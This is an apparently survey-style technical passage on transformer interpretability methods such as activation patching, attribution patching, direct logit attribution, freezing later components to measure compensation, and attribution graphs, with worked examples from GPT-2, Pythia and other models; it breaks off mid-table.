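Patching in a value from a matched corrupted prompt changes only the detail under study. Mueller and colleagues describe such replacements as precise but prone to miss relevant components, because they reveal only those that respond to that one contrast. Ablation has the opposite fault of picking out irrelevant components. For example, if the task is to choose between "is" and "are", ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may lower the score for "is" on sentences about a dog, even though the neuron has no general role in grammar.

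Zero ablation requires no second prompt or dataset, but zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues rejected it. Mean ablation, which they preferred, keeps a head's constant output but requires a dataset to average over. Resampling from a random prompt gives a value that the component actually produces, but it brings in that prompt's content, so the researcher needs several samples.

The researcher also chooses where in the sentence to overwrite the component. Patching a head at every position captures its whole effect in one run. Patching one position at a time takes many more runs but shows where the head matters. In the IOI circuit, an induction head should matter at the second "John", and a name mover at the last word. The number of runs grows quickly for smaller components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in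 Chinchilla 70B.

Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once because a single layer's effect may be too small to stand out. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect of these windows with the sum of the single-layer effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, respectively. The layers in a window may do something together that none of them does alone, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the peak should be attributed to the whole window rather than to its central layer. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers.

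Noising a group can also have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of noising each component alone, because the group may include a component and its backup. In the toy network Backup, noising *A* lowers the score by 1 and noising *B* does nothing, but noising both lowers it by 4.

Finally, averaging over prompts can hide effects. Kramár and colleagues found that a component often raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others, so they averaged the absolute values of their estimates. This prevents effects on different prompts from cancelling, but the average no longer shows whether the component helps or hurts. A component that matters only for one particular name will still have a small average effect, even if its effect on that name is large.

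### From gender bias to arithmetic

Researchers were already forcing individual neurons on or off by 2017. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues made this a systematic search, using Pearl's definitions to study gender bias in GPT-2.

In one set of prompts, Vig and colleagues used openings like "The nurse said that". GPT-2 continued this one with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect of this swap as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Across 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions, the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112. In a copy of the model with random weights it was 0.12, so the bias came from training.

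To find the neurons responsible, they kept the word "nurse" in the prompt and set a neuron to the value it would have had for "man". They called the resulting change an indirect effect of replacing "nurse" with "man". If we consider the neuron to be the treatment, the same change is the neuron's total effect in the "nurse" run. Patching the most influential 4% of neurons together had as large an effect as patching all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it.

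The experiment on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The swap changed "she" to "he". Patching overwrote each head's attention weights, and the head then computed its output from the new weights. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

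Vig and colleagues also reported that neurons act synergistically. In GPT-2 small, the effects of patching neurons one at a time added up to 4.0, compared with 112 for patching them all together. Some of that gap comes from scoring the model by a ratio of two probabilities. This ratio is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. Two neurons that each multiply the ratio by 10 have individual effects of 9 and a combined effect of 99, although neither influences the other. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the logit difference by about 4.5.

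Later studies varied the basic experiment. According to Mueller and colleagues, Finlayson and colleagues patched neurons one by one in a 2021 study of subject-verb agreement. The study's score measured whether the model completed a sentence correctly, whereas Vig and colleagues had measured a bias.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) studied how models with up to 7 billion parameters answer questions such as "How much is 11 plus 17?" Patching single neurons was impractical at that size, so they patched the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer at each position. Their score combined the rise in the probability of one prompt's answer with the fall in the probability of the other's.

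A layer might have a large effect because it carries the numbers in the question or because it carries the result, and an ordinary prompt pair changes both. To separate these explanations, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs that have the same sum, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the effect of the MLP layers around layer 20 at the last position dropped sharply, while the attention layers with the largest effects stayed much the same. This suggests that attention brings the numbers to the last position and the later MLP layers produce the result.

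The survey by Mueller and colleagues (journal version 2026) describes the same search as standard practice when the components are few enough to list. Researchers patch each one, rank them by effect and keep the highest-ranked. Mueller and colleagues consider heads, neurons or whole layers adequate for locating a behaviour, but they favour directions in activation space for explaining it, since a single head or neuron often has several unrelated functions. They also note that most studies still devise their own evaluations, which makes results hard to compare. Because one run per component takes too much compute in large models, many researchers now estimate the effects from gradients.

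### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Kramár and colleagues credit to a 2022 post by Neel Nanda, replaces the patched run with a straight-line approximation. Let *n* be a component's output and *Y* the score. Then

estimated total effect = (*n*_clean − *n*_corrupted) · ∂*Y*/∂*n*

The gradient ∂*Y*/∂*n*, computed in the clean run, is the rate at which the score changes with the component's output, including all effects through later components. Multiplying this gradient by the change in the component's output gives an estimate of the fall in the score. Estimating the effects of all components for a prompt pair takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which gives all the gradients.

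The estimate is accurate if the score changes almost linearly with the component's value. Kramár and colleagues found that attention often fails this condition. When a head already gives almost all its attention to one word, a small change in its query barely changes the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But the full change to the corrupted value may redirect the head's attention completely. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that.

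Backup shows the opposite error. On the clean input, *A* outputs 4 and *B* supplies nothing until *A* falls below 3, so the gradient includes no reaction from *B*. The estimated effect of *A* is 4, which is its direct effect, while its total effect is 1. A gradient describes small changes, so it misses a backup that responds only to large ones. Mueller and colleagues mention variants inspired by integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over points between the two values. In Backup, averaging over all values of *A* from 4 to 0 gives the correct answer of 1, but in a real model each additional point requires more computation.

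Kramár and colleagues recommend actually patching the highest-ranked components as a second step, to catch overestimates. Underestimates are more dangerous because low-ranked components don't get this check. To limit the risk, Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate a statistical bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

### When direct and indirect effects nearly cancel

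Compensation makes gradient-based estimates more likely to understate a component's total effect. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 4 and later components offset most of it, giving an indirect effect of −3.8 and a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient-based estimate of the direct effect is correct but the compensation is overestimated by 5%, the estimated indirect effect is −3.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, which is 20 times too small.

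Kramár and colleagues correct for this with a procedure called GradDrop. Together with the attention fix, it makes up their method AtP\*. For a model with *L* layers, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations, as before.
2. Pick one layer and set the gradient through its output to zero, which amounts to holding that output at its clean value.
3. Compute the estimate for every component with this altered gradient.
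4. Repeat for each of the other layers.
5. For each component, add up the sizes of its *L* estimates, ignoring signs, and divide by *L* − 1. The divisor is *L* − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

If the component in the example is in the first of 12 layers, and a single later layer does all the compensating, the numbers are:

| Layer dropped | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The component's own | 0 |
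| The compensating layer | 4.00 |
| Each of the other ten | 0.01 |
| GradDrop score, (4.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 | 0.37 |

The component now scores 0.37 instead of 0.01, enough to move it up the list for patching. The score would be the same if four layers shared the compensation equally, with each route passing through only one of them. The total effect is 0.2, and the new score isn't a better measurement of it, because mixing in an estimate without the compensation pulls the score towards the direct effect. The researcher still has to patch the component to measure the total effect.

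Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons in the open model Pythia-12B. The original prompt asked which country Barcelona is in, and the corrupted prompt asked the same about Beijing. They highlighted three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had badly underrated and GradDrop recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effect, as one would expect if later components were cancelling it. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why attribution patching underrated it. Indirect routes with opposing effects might explain it, since GradDrop can separate those too.

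GradDrop requires up to one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts. The near-cancellation tends to occur on particular prompt pairs, so a component missed on one pair will usually show up on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for single prompt pairs and leave GradDrop out for a set of pairs.

### Routes and repairs

A large total effect, measured by actual patching, shows that the output depends on the component for the prompts and replacement used, when everything after the component can respond to the change. This is the right number for someone who wants to know what will happen to the model if they remove a head.

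Patching a component does not show the route by which it affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two arrangements of components *A* and *B*. In one, *A* affects the output only through *B*. In the other, *A* writes to the output directly, and *B* reads what *A* wrote and boosts or dampens it. Patching *A* and *B* in turn can give identical results in both arrangements. Similarly, the large effect that Wang and colleagues produced by patching the S-inhibition heads does not show that these heads work by influencing the name movers, because heads that write the name themselves could also have produced it.

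The total effect also leaves out any loss that later components compensated for. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very concerned about this. They cite McGrath and colleagues' finding that compensation restores about 70% of a lost contribution, and argue that the remaining 30% is usually large enough to notice. The name movers are a harder case. Their total effect is 0.28, which can't distinguish them from a group of heads that contributed only 0.28 and had no backups. GradDrop can't distinguish them either, because it corrects poor estimates of the total effect, and 0.28 is already the correct value.

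## Measuring a component's direct effect on the output

Researchers can get the name movers' other figure, 2.52, without patching, by using direct logit attribution. They run the model once, save every component's output at the last position, and calculate how much each output adds to the logit difference. Patching, by contrast, needs a separate run for each component.

### From a sum of writes to a direct effect

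The logit difference in a single run is the sum of what the components' writes at the last position contribute:

*Y* = Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *u*) / σ

The starting encoding counts as one of the terms. The direction *u* combines a learned gain for each coordinate with the unembedding matrix, both of which are fixed linear steps. GPT-2's version of the normalization also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a bias. Subtracting the mean is linear, so *u* can include it, and the bias only adds a constant.

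Now replace component *i*'s write with some other vector *w̃*ᵢ, and hold σ and every other write at their clean values. The other terms cancel, which leaves

direct effect = (*w*ᵢ · *u*) / σ − (*w̃*ᵢ · *u*) / σ

The first term is the component's contribution, *c*ᵢ. Under zero ablation, *w̃*ᵢ is zero, so the contribution equals the direct effect. If the replacement comes from another prompt, the two differ by the second term, which is the amount the replacement adds to the answer's score. McGrath and colleagues give this derivation for whole layers. They consider the second term negligible when the other prompt is well chosen, because an output computed for a different question should not raise this answer's score. The assumption fails for a component whose output is much the same on every prompt.

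A head's write is a sum over the positions it attends to, so researchers can split its contribution by source position. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, did this to find heads that retrieve facts from long texts. They illustrate the benefit with a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant phrase, "Eiffel Tower", but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while another gives the phrase only 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

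### When the scale changes

The derivation held σ fixed, but σ depends on the whole final vector, so removing a component changes σ. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, σ is the length of the final vector, and the score is ten times the first coordinate divided by σ. Three components write (1, 8), (3, 4) and (2, −4), which sum to a final vector of (6, 8). Its length is 10, so the score is 6.

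| Component | Write | Contribution, with σ fixed at 10 | σ after removal | Score after removal | Fall in score, with σ recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | (1, 8) | 1 | 5 | 10 | −4 |
| *B* | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| *C* | (2, −4) | 2 | 12.65 | 3.16 | 2.84 |

With σ fixed, the three contributions add up to the score. If σ is recomputed after each removal, the resulting changes in the score don't add up to it, and none is close to the component's contribution. *A* contributes +1, but removing it raises the score, because most of what it wrote lengthened the vector without favouring the answer. *B* points the same way as the whole vector, so removing it halves both the first coordinate and the length, leaving the score unchanged. Removing *C* lengthens the vector, which shrinks the contributions of the other two.

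If σ changes to σ′, and *k* = σ/σ′, the fall in the score is

*k* · *c*ᵢ − (*k* − 1) · *Y*

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the same formula with the opposite sign. The second term rescales the entire score, so even a small change in σ can matter. With a score of 10 and *k* = 1.02, removing a component that contributes 0.2 lowers the score by only 0.004.

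*k* is further from 1 in the toy network than in real models, because each of the toy network's components supplies a large part of the vector. In real models *k* still tends to fall on the same side of 1. Rushing and Nanda studied a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its contribution was highest. *k* was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when they resampled the head's output, 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's contribution was positive. Only the final normalization comes after such a head in Pythia models, so only the change of scale can explain the rise.

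The error from holding σ fixed is proportional to the score, so it is usually smaller for a logit difference of a few units than for the logit of the correct token. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small. They compared each head's contribution with the change from subtracting the head's write from the final vector and recomputing σ. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of that change, and it was zero in a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalization. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed growing numbers of heads from GPT-2 XL on IOI prompts, where the intact logit difference was roughly 4.5. Normalization never accounted for more than 0.21 of the change.

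Baroni and colleagues reserve the term "direct effect" for the effect with σ recomputed, and treat direct logit attribution as an approximation to it. McGrath and colleagues include σ among the things to hold fixed. The fixed version splits the score of an actual run into terms that sum to it. The recomputed version also includes a change in how much every other component's write contributes to the score, which is hard to describe as something the altered component wrote.

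### Which components can have a direct effect

Only what a component writes at the last position can affect the answer directly, because anything written at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head in a later layer. The last layer has no later heads, so what it writes at earlier positions has no effect on the answer.

Nine of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit (the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads) act mainly at earlier positions, where their output can't directly affect the answer, so a direct effect of zero doesn't indicate how important they are. The other 17 heads act at the last position and could write to the answer. A near-zero value is therefore informative for the S-inhibition heads, because they could have written a name but did not. Every head also produces some output at the last position, so even an induction head can have a small direct effect.

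The last token's embedding also has a direct route to the output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this route can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". On an IOI prompt the last token is "to", so its embedding may favour a common name over a rare one, but it cannot reflect who gave the drink to whom.

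### Components that only supply others

Even at the last position, a component may affect the output only by changing the input to later components. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers in the Chinchilla model had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Direct logit attribution credits the components that write the answer directly to the output, so it misses the contribution of earlier components like these.

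Ranking components by their contribution can still find ones that matter. Gema and colleagues scored each attention head by what it contributed from the relevant passage, minus what it contributed from an equal length of other text. When they ablated the 50 highest-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B, its score on a retrieval benchmark fell from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. But the ranking often disagreed with activation patching about which individual heads mattered most. The two methods' top tens shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues note that their score assumes a direct path from head to output. This assumption is more accurate near the output, so the score could favour late layers, though patching also placed its top heads in the upper layers of both models.

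### A write that later heads erase

A component's output stays in the sum to the end, but a later component can cancel it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some heads and neurons do this as "memory management", clearing space in the stream for other information. In a toy case, *A* writes 4 towards the answer, and *E* reads *A* and writes −4. Direct logit attribution correctly gives +4 for *A* and −4 for *E*, but someone who looked only at *A* would think it had promoted the answer, when the two writes cancel.

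Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a real case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code. To track how much of a component's write *b* remains in the stream *a*, they calculated the projection ratio

(*a* · *b*) / |*b*|²

which is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if nothing of it remains. Over 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head 0.2 was about 1 from the moment it wrote until the end of layer 1. After the attention heads in layer 2 it was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of head 0.2's output.

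Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to head 0.2 by subtracting head 0.2's output from the stream these heads used to compute their values, leaving their attention unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91. It fell in the later layers, so other components also seem to contribute to the erasure.

Next, to measure the effect on attribution, they took the model's two most likely next tokens at each position in 30 training samples and calculated how much head 0.2 and the erasing heads each contributed to the difference between the two tokens' logits. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on head 0.2. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what head 0.2 appeared to contribute. Perfect erasure would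 give −1 for both. In the study's first version, a forum post also titled *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, the correlation was only −0.16 when the erasing heads' whole output was counted, possibly because those heads do many other things. A researcher who compared only the heads' whole contributions could easily miss the erasure.

Finally, Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts designed to mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom", scoring it 1.07 higher than "top". Head 0.2 contributed substantially to that lead. But when they computed the head's output from unrelated text, its contribution hardly changed, whereas the same replacement greatly changed the contributions of the four other heads they tested. Head 0.2 seems to carry information about position in the text, and its output happens to line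 up with the unembedding of "bottom".

They conclude that head 0.2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. By the formula above, it does contribute directly, because its write is in the final sum along with the writes that oppose it. The cupboard test shows that this contribution is unrelated to the prompt. That is different from showing erasure, since a head's contribution could be unrelated to the prompt even if no later head erased its output. Head 0.2 is also the case in which the second term of the formula is not negligible. Zero ablation gives it a large direct effect, and resampling gives it almost none.

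The study covers one head in one small model. Its advice, which takes little effort to follow, is to use prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental alignments average out, and to check the results with activation patching.

### How common opposing writes are

Evidence from larger models suggests that some opposition between components is normal. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the cosine between the two layers' additions averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly reverses the one before it. GPT-2 did not show this pattern. Patrawala and colleagues interpret it as each layer adding candidate features and the next layer removing the unsuitable ones.

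Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, tested that interpretation by replacing a layer's write with a random vector of the same length. If the next layer were rejecting content, it should have opposed the random vector much less. But in the six models with the clearest cancellation, 55% to 70% of the cancellation would have remained if the next layer had opposed the real write only as strongly as a random one. They traced the effect mainly to MLP neurons that are nominally switched off. The activation function is slightly negative for these neurons, so many of them write back a small negative multiple of what they read. When they set those negative values to zero in a single MLP layer, the cosine rose from about −0.2 to about zero.

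This doesn't explain the erasure in GELU-4L, which is nearly complete and comes from attention heads. It does suggest a control that Janiak and colleagues did not run, giving the erasing heads a random vector in place of head 0.2's output. For direct logit attribution, the size of the opposition matters more than the reason for it. In five of the models Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, the next layer on balance cancelled 14% to 24% of what a layer wrote, but the method still counts the full write as the earlier layer's contribution.

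Early writes pass through more layers before the output. Oskin (2026) found in *Through the Looking Glass* that, in a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture, a write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while a write in the last third kept up to eight tenths. A large contribution from an early component therefore needs more checking than one from a late component.

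### What a contribution says about a role

A direct effect measures what a component writes to the answer while the rest of the network runs normally. The name movers' direct effect of 2.52 is good evidence that they write the name, and it would be the same if the model had no backups.

The answer depends on a component if removing that component would change the answer. Contributions measured in the intact run can't show whether it would, partly because many of them cancel. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. A component can therefore contribute as much as the whole net score and still be dispensable, if others oppose it or would respond to its loss. Gema and colleagues tested heads at the bottom of their ranking, which had large contributions but drew them mostly from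 text outside the relevant passage. Ablating them harmed retrieval no more than ablating random heads.

Some researchers therefore use contributions only to choose which components to test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their writes along the logit-difference direction, then ablates or patches the selected heads together. It does not assume that the ranking scores add up to the effect of the intervention. The second step is necessary because a contribution can differ greatly from the effect of removal. The name movers, for example, contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28.

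## Freezing later components so that they cannot compensate

Direct logit attribution gives the name movers' effect when nothing after them can change, and ordinary ablation gives it when everything can. To measure something in between, researchers freeze part of the network. They alter a component, hold chosen later parts at fixed values, and let the rest respond. The basic procedure has four steps:

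1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of every part to be held.
2. Run the prompt again with the component altered.
3. Each time this run reaches a held part, overwrite what that part has just computed with the saved value. Let every other part compute from the input it receives.
4. Subtract the new score from the clean one.

The effect this estimates depends on what the researcher holds:

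| Held | Free to respond | Effect estimated |
|---|---|---|
| All later components | Only the final sum and its normalization | Direct effect |
| Attention patterns and normalization | MLP layers, and the content that heads copy | Effect along routes that neither redirect attention nor rescale the stream |
| Selected heads | All other components | Total effect without those heads' reaction |
| One class, such as the MLP layers | The other class | Effect along routes that avoid the held class |

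Researchers can also hold everything except one connection, as they do in path patching.

### Choosing the value

To stop a component from reacting, the researcher holds it at the value it had before the alteration. That is the clean value in noising and the corrupted value in denoising, which starts from a corrupted run. Holding the component at any other value is a second alteration, so the baseline then has to be a run with the same components held and the component of interest left alone. In the toy network Gate, for example, holding *G* at 0 lowers the score from 4 to 0 by itself, so that fall is not an effect of *A*.

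When researchers freeze all later components, the values they choose make little difference, because those values affect the result only through the normalization scale σ. Researchers measure a natural direct effect if they freeze the components at each prompt's own values from the starting run, whether clean or corrupted, and a controlled direct effect if they use a mean for every prompt.

The frozen value matters much more for attention patterns. On a clean IOI prompt, a name mover head attends mainly to "Mary", so a change in the information at that position reaches the output. If the head used a pattern saved from a prompt whose answer is "John", little of the change would get through. An average of the two patterns would let part of it through.

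The choice of frozen value also matters when selected heads are frozen. A backup head frozen at its clean output keeps contributing what it did before the ablation. Freezing it at zero removes that contribution as well, and if it were frozen at an output saved from a prompt whose answer is "John", it would write the wrong name.

### Severing the MLP layers

Meng and colleagues froze a whole class of component in their 2022 study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They had found that restoring the clean residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, in a run with noise on that name, could bring back the right answer. To find out whether this depended on the MLP layers, they did the following:

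1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the MLP outputs at that token.
2. Run it again, restoring the clean stream at that token after one chosen layer.
3. Hold the later MLP layers at that token at their saved corrupted outputs, so that they cannot react to the restored information.
4. Compare the gain in the answer's probability with the gain when the MLP layers are free.

Meng and colleagues called this severing the MLP layers. It removed most of the effect of restoring the stream at early layers, but restoring it at later layers worked about as well as before. Severing the attention layers produced no such contrast. They concluded that the MLP layers in the middle of the network are essential for recalling the fact.

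This is denoising, so holding the MLP layers at their corrupted values is the right way to keep them from reacting. The severed run estimates the part of the pure indirect effect that avoids the MLP layers at that token. The loss from severing therefore covers every route through at least one of those layers, even routes that also pass through attention heads. Severing attention blocks some of the same routes, so the two losses need not add up to the whole effect. The experiment also used noise for the corruption, which Zhang and Nanda found exaggerates the peak in the middle layers.

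### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Holding attention patterns and normalization scales fixed makes much of a transformer linear. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors it reads from the residual stream, so once the attention weights are fixed, doubling those vectors doubles the output. Normalization is also linear once its scale σ is fixed, so only the MLP layers remain non-linear.

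Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs from millions of features, of which only about a hundred are active on a typical token. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the method works as follows:

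1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and normalization scales.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers, and add an error term wherever its output differs from the original.
3. Hold the patterns, scales and error terms constant. On this prompt, the new model now gives exactly the original output.
4. For each pair of active features, calculate how much the earlier one adds to the input of the later one.

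The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are features, input tokens, error terms and output logits, and the edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the value

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, and *w*(*s* → *t*) adds up all the routes from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active. If *s* were removed and every other feature held, the input to *t* would fall by exactly *A*(*s* → *t*).

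An edge is therefore a direct effect relative to a set of variables that excludes the attention heads. A route through three heads counts as direct if it passes through no other feature. An effect that passes through other features appears as a path of several edges. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for an open-source tool that builds these graphs, also describes their edges as direct effects.

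Ameisen and colleagues check a graph by changing features in the original model and seeing whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They call their main procedure constrained patching:

1. Choose a feature and a range of layers.
2. Calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be if the feature's activation were, say, multiplied by −1.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values, and hold attention patterns at their original values everywhere.
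4. Let the MLP layers after the range compute as usual.

Because the outputs in the range are fixed, a change at its first layer cannot cause further changes in the MLP layers within it. This keeps the intervention precise but can block the effect the researcher is looking for. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" act mostly through intermediate features from layer 13 onward. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expect the intervention to have less effect as its range extends past layer 13, because it then fixes the features that would pass the change on. Their alternative, iterative patching, captures these further changes by recomputing the features inside the range, but errors accumulate as the transcoder repeatedly encodes and decodes the stream.

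Constrained patching is a weak test of single edges. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it will almost certainly confirm direct edges, because with attention frozen, it measures the same fixed linear weights from which they calculated the edge. If the graph shows *A* exciting *B*, and *B* exciting *C*, then suppressing *A* will reduce *B* almost automatically, so only the effect on *C* is informative. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. This is good evidence that the graphs describe what happens with attention fixed. The experiment can't reveal how the attention patterns would react, because it holds them fixed too.

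The drawback of freezing attention is clearest when a model's main task is to find the right word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before. When the same model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified it. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. On an IOI prompt, such a graph would miss most of what the S-inhibition heads do, because these heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

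Later work has kept the restriction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes the same quantities and notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out the features' influence on attention patterns. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also treats attention and normalization as constants. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to an image generator, says its graph explains where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there.

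Freezing attention doesn't prevent compensation in general, because later heads still copy whatever is in the stream, and later MLP layers can still respond to it. Freezing normalization has a narrower purpose. Gong and colleagues used it to check whether the backups in GPT-2 small only seemed to respond because σ had changed. They measured how much the effect of ablating each backup grew once the name movers were removed. With every normalization scale held at its intact value, 81% of that growth remained, so most of it came from something other than rescaling.

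### Holding the backups in GPT-2 small

A more direct way to test for compensation is to freeze the components suspected of compensating. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, then froze the outputs of other heads at the last position to their values in the intact model. The table below shows how far the logit difference fell in each case from its intact value of 2.57.

| Treatment of later heads after removing the name movers | Fall in logit difference |
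|---|---|
| All free to respond | 0.28 |
| Eight documented backups held at intact outputs | 0.85 |
| Eight heads chosen without labels held at intact outputs | 1.18 |
| Eight documented backups set to zero | 1.30 |
| All later components and normalization held | 2.52 |

Freezing the eight documented backups adds a further 0.57 to the drop, so their reaction does protect the answer. Two of them, 9.0 and 9.7, are in a layer the ablation cannot affect, so the extra drop comes from the other six.

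The loss is smaller than the backups' contributions would suggest. Their combined contribution had risen by 1.11, yet preventing the reaction cost only about half of that. The other components were still free, and they apparently made up the rest. Setting the backups to zero costs a further 1.02 instead of 0.57 because it also removes the 0.57 they were contributing in the intact model. (The two 0.57s are a coincidence.)

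The third row uses the eight heads whose ablation effects grow the most after the name movers are removed. This selection does not use the list of documented backups, but on average four of the eight were on it. Holding all eight caused a drop of 0.90. Holding eight random heads caused a drop of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 over four sets of prompts.

A larger loss does not mean that a selection method is better at finding backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient method caused a loss of 1.36, although none was a documented backup. Freezing heads chosen by how much their contribution to the answer rose caused a loss of 1.62, but this selection often included negative name mover 10.7. When that head is held at its intact output, it keeps writing against "Mary" as strongly as before, and the name movers are no longer there to outweigh it. The freezing test shows that a head's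 reaction mattered, but not whether the head began to help the answer or stopped opposing it.

### Holding two kinds of response in larger models

Gupta and colleagues separated these two reactions in six Pythia models. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name, aiming for a similar loss of direct contribution in each model. They then compared three conditions on 2,000 new IOI prompts. In the first, all other components were free to respond. In the second, they held selected backup heads at their clean outputs at the answer position. In the third, they also held two copy-suppression heads. These heads attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small.

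They chose the backups on a separate set of prompts, taking the smallest group of heads that supplied 90% of the positive response among the remaining heads. That group had one head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall, all free | Fall, backups held | Fall, both held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
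| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, removing the heads slightly improved the score when everything else could respond. At 410M, most of the compensation came from the copy-suppression heads, since freezing the backups changed little and freezing both kinds brought the fall in score close to the full contribution removed. At 12B, freezing the backups added 0.30 to the fall, and freezing the copy-suppression heads added another 0.14. The 1.4B figures need some caution because the researchers had only weakened the last of the heads they were removing. Its remaining output changed when they froze the backups, which reduced the contribution removed to 0.71.

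With both kinds of head held, the fall exceeded the contribution removed in four of the six models, by almost 0.9 at 2.8B but by only 0.02 at 1B. This may seem impossible if the direct effect is what a component does when nothing compensates. But the researchers had held only some of the later components. In any of these runs,

fall = contribution removed − net change in everything else

where "everything else" includes the other components' contributions and the effect of normalization. If the parts that are still free lose more than they gain, the fall is larger than the contribution removed. At 12B, their net loss was about 0.17.

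This can happen if we add to the toy network Backup a third component, *C*, whose output is half of *A*'s. On the clean input, *A* supplies 4, *B* supplies 0 and *C* supplies 2, so the score is 6.

| After setting *A* to 0 | *B* | *C* | Score | Fall |
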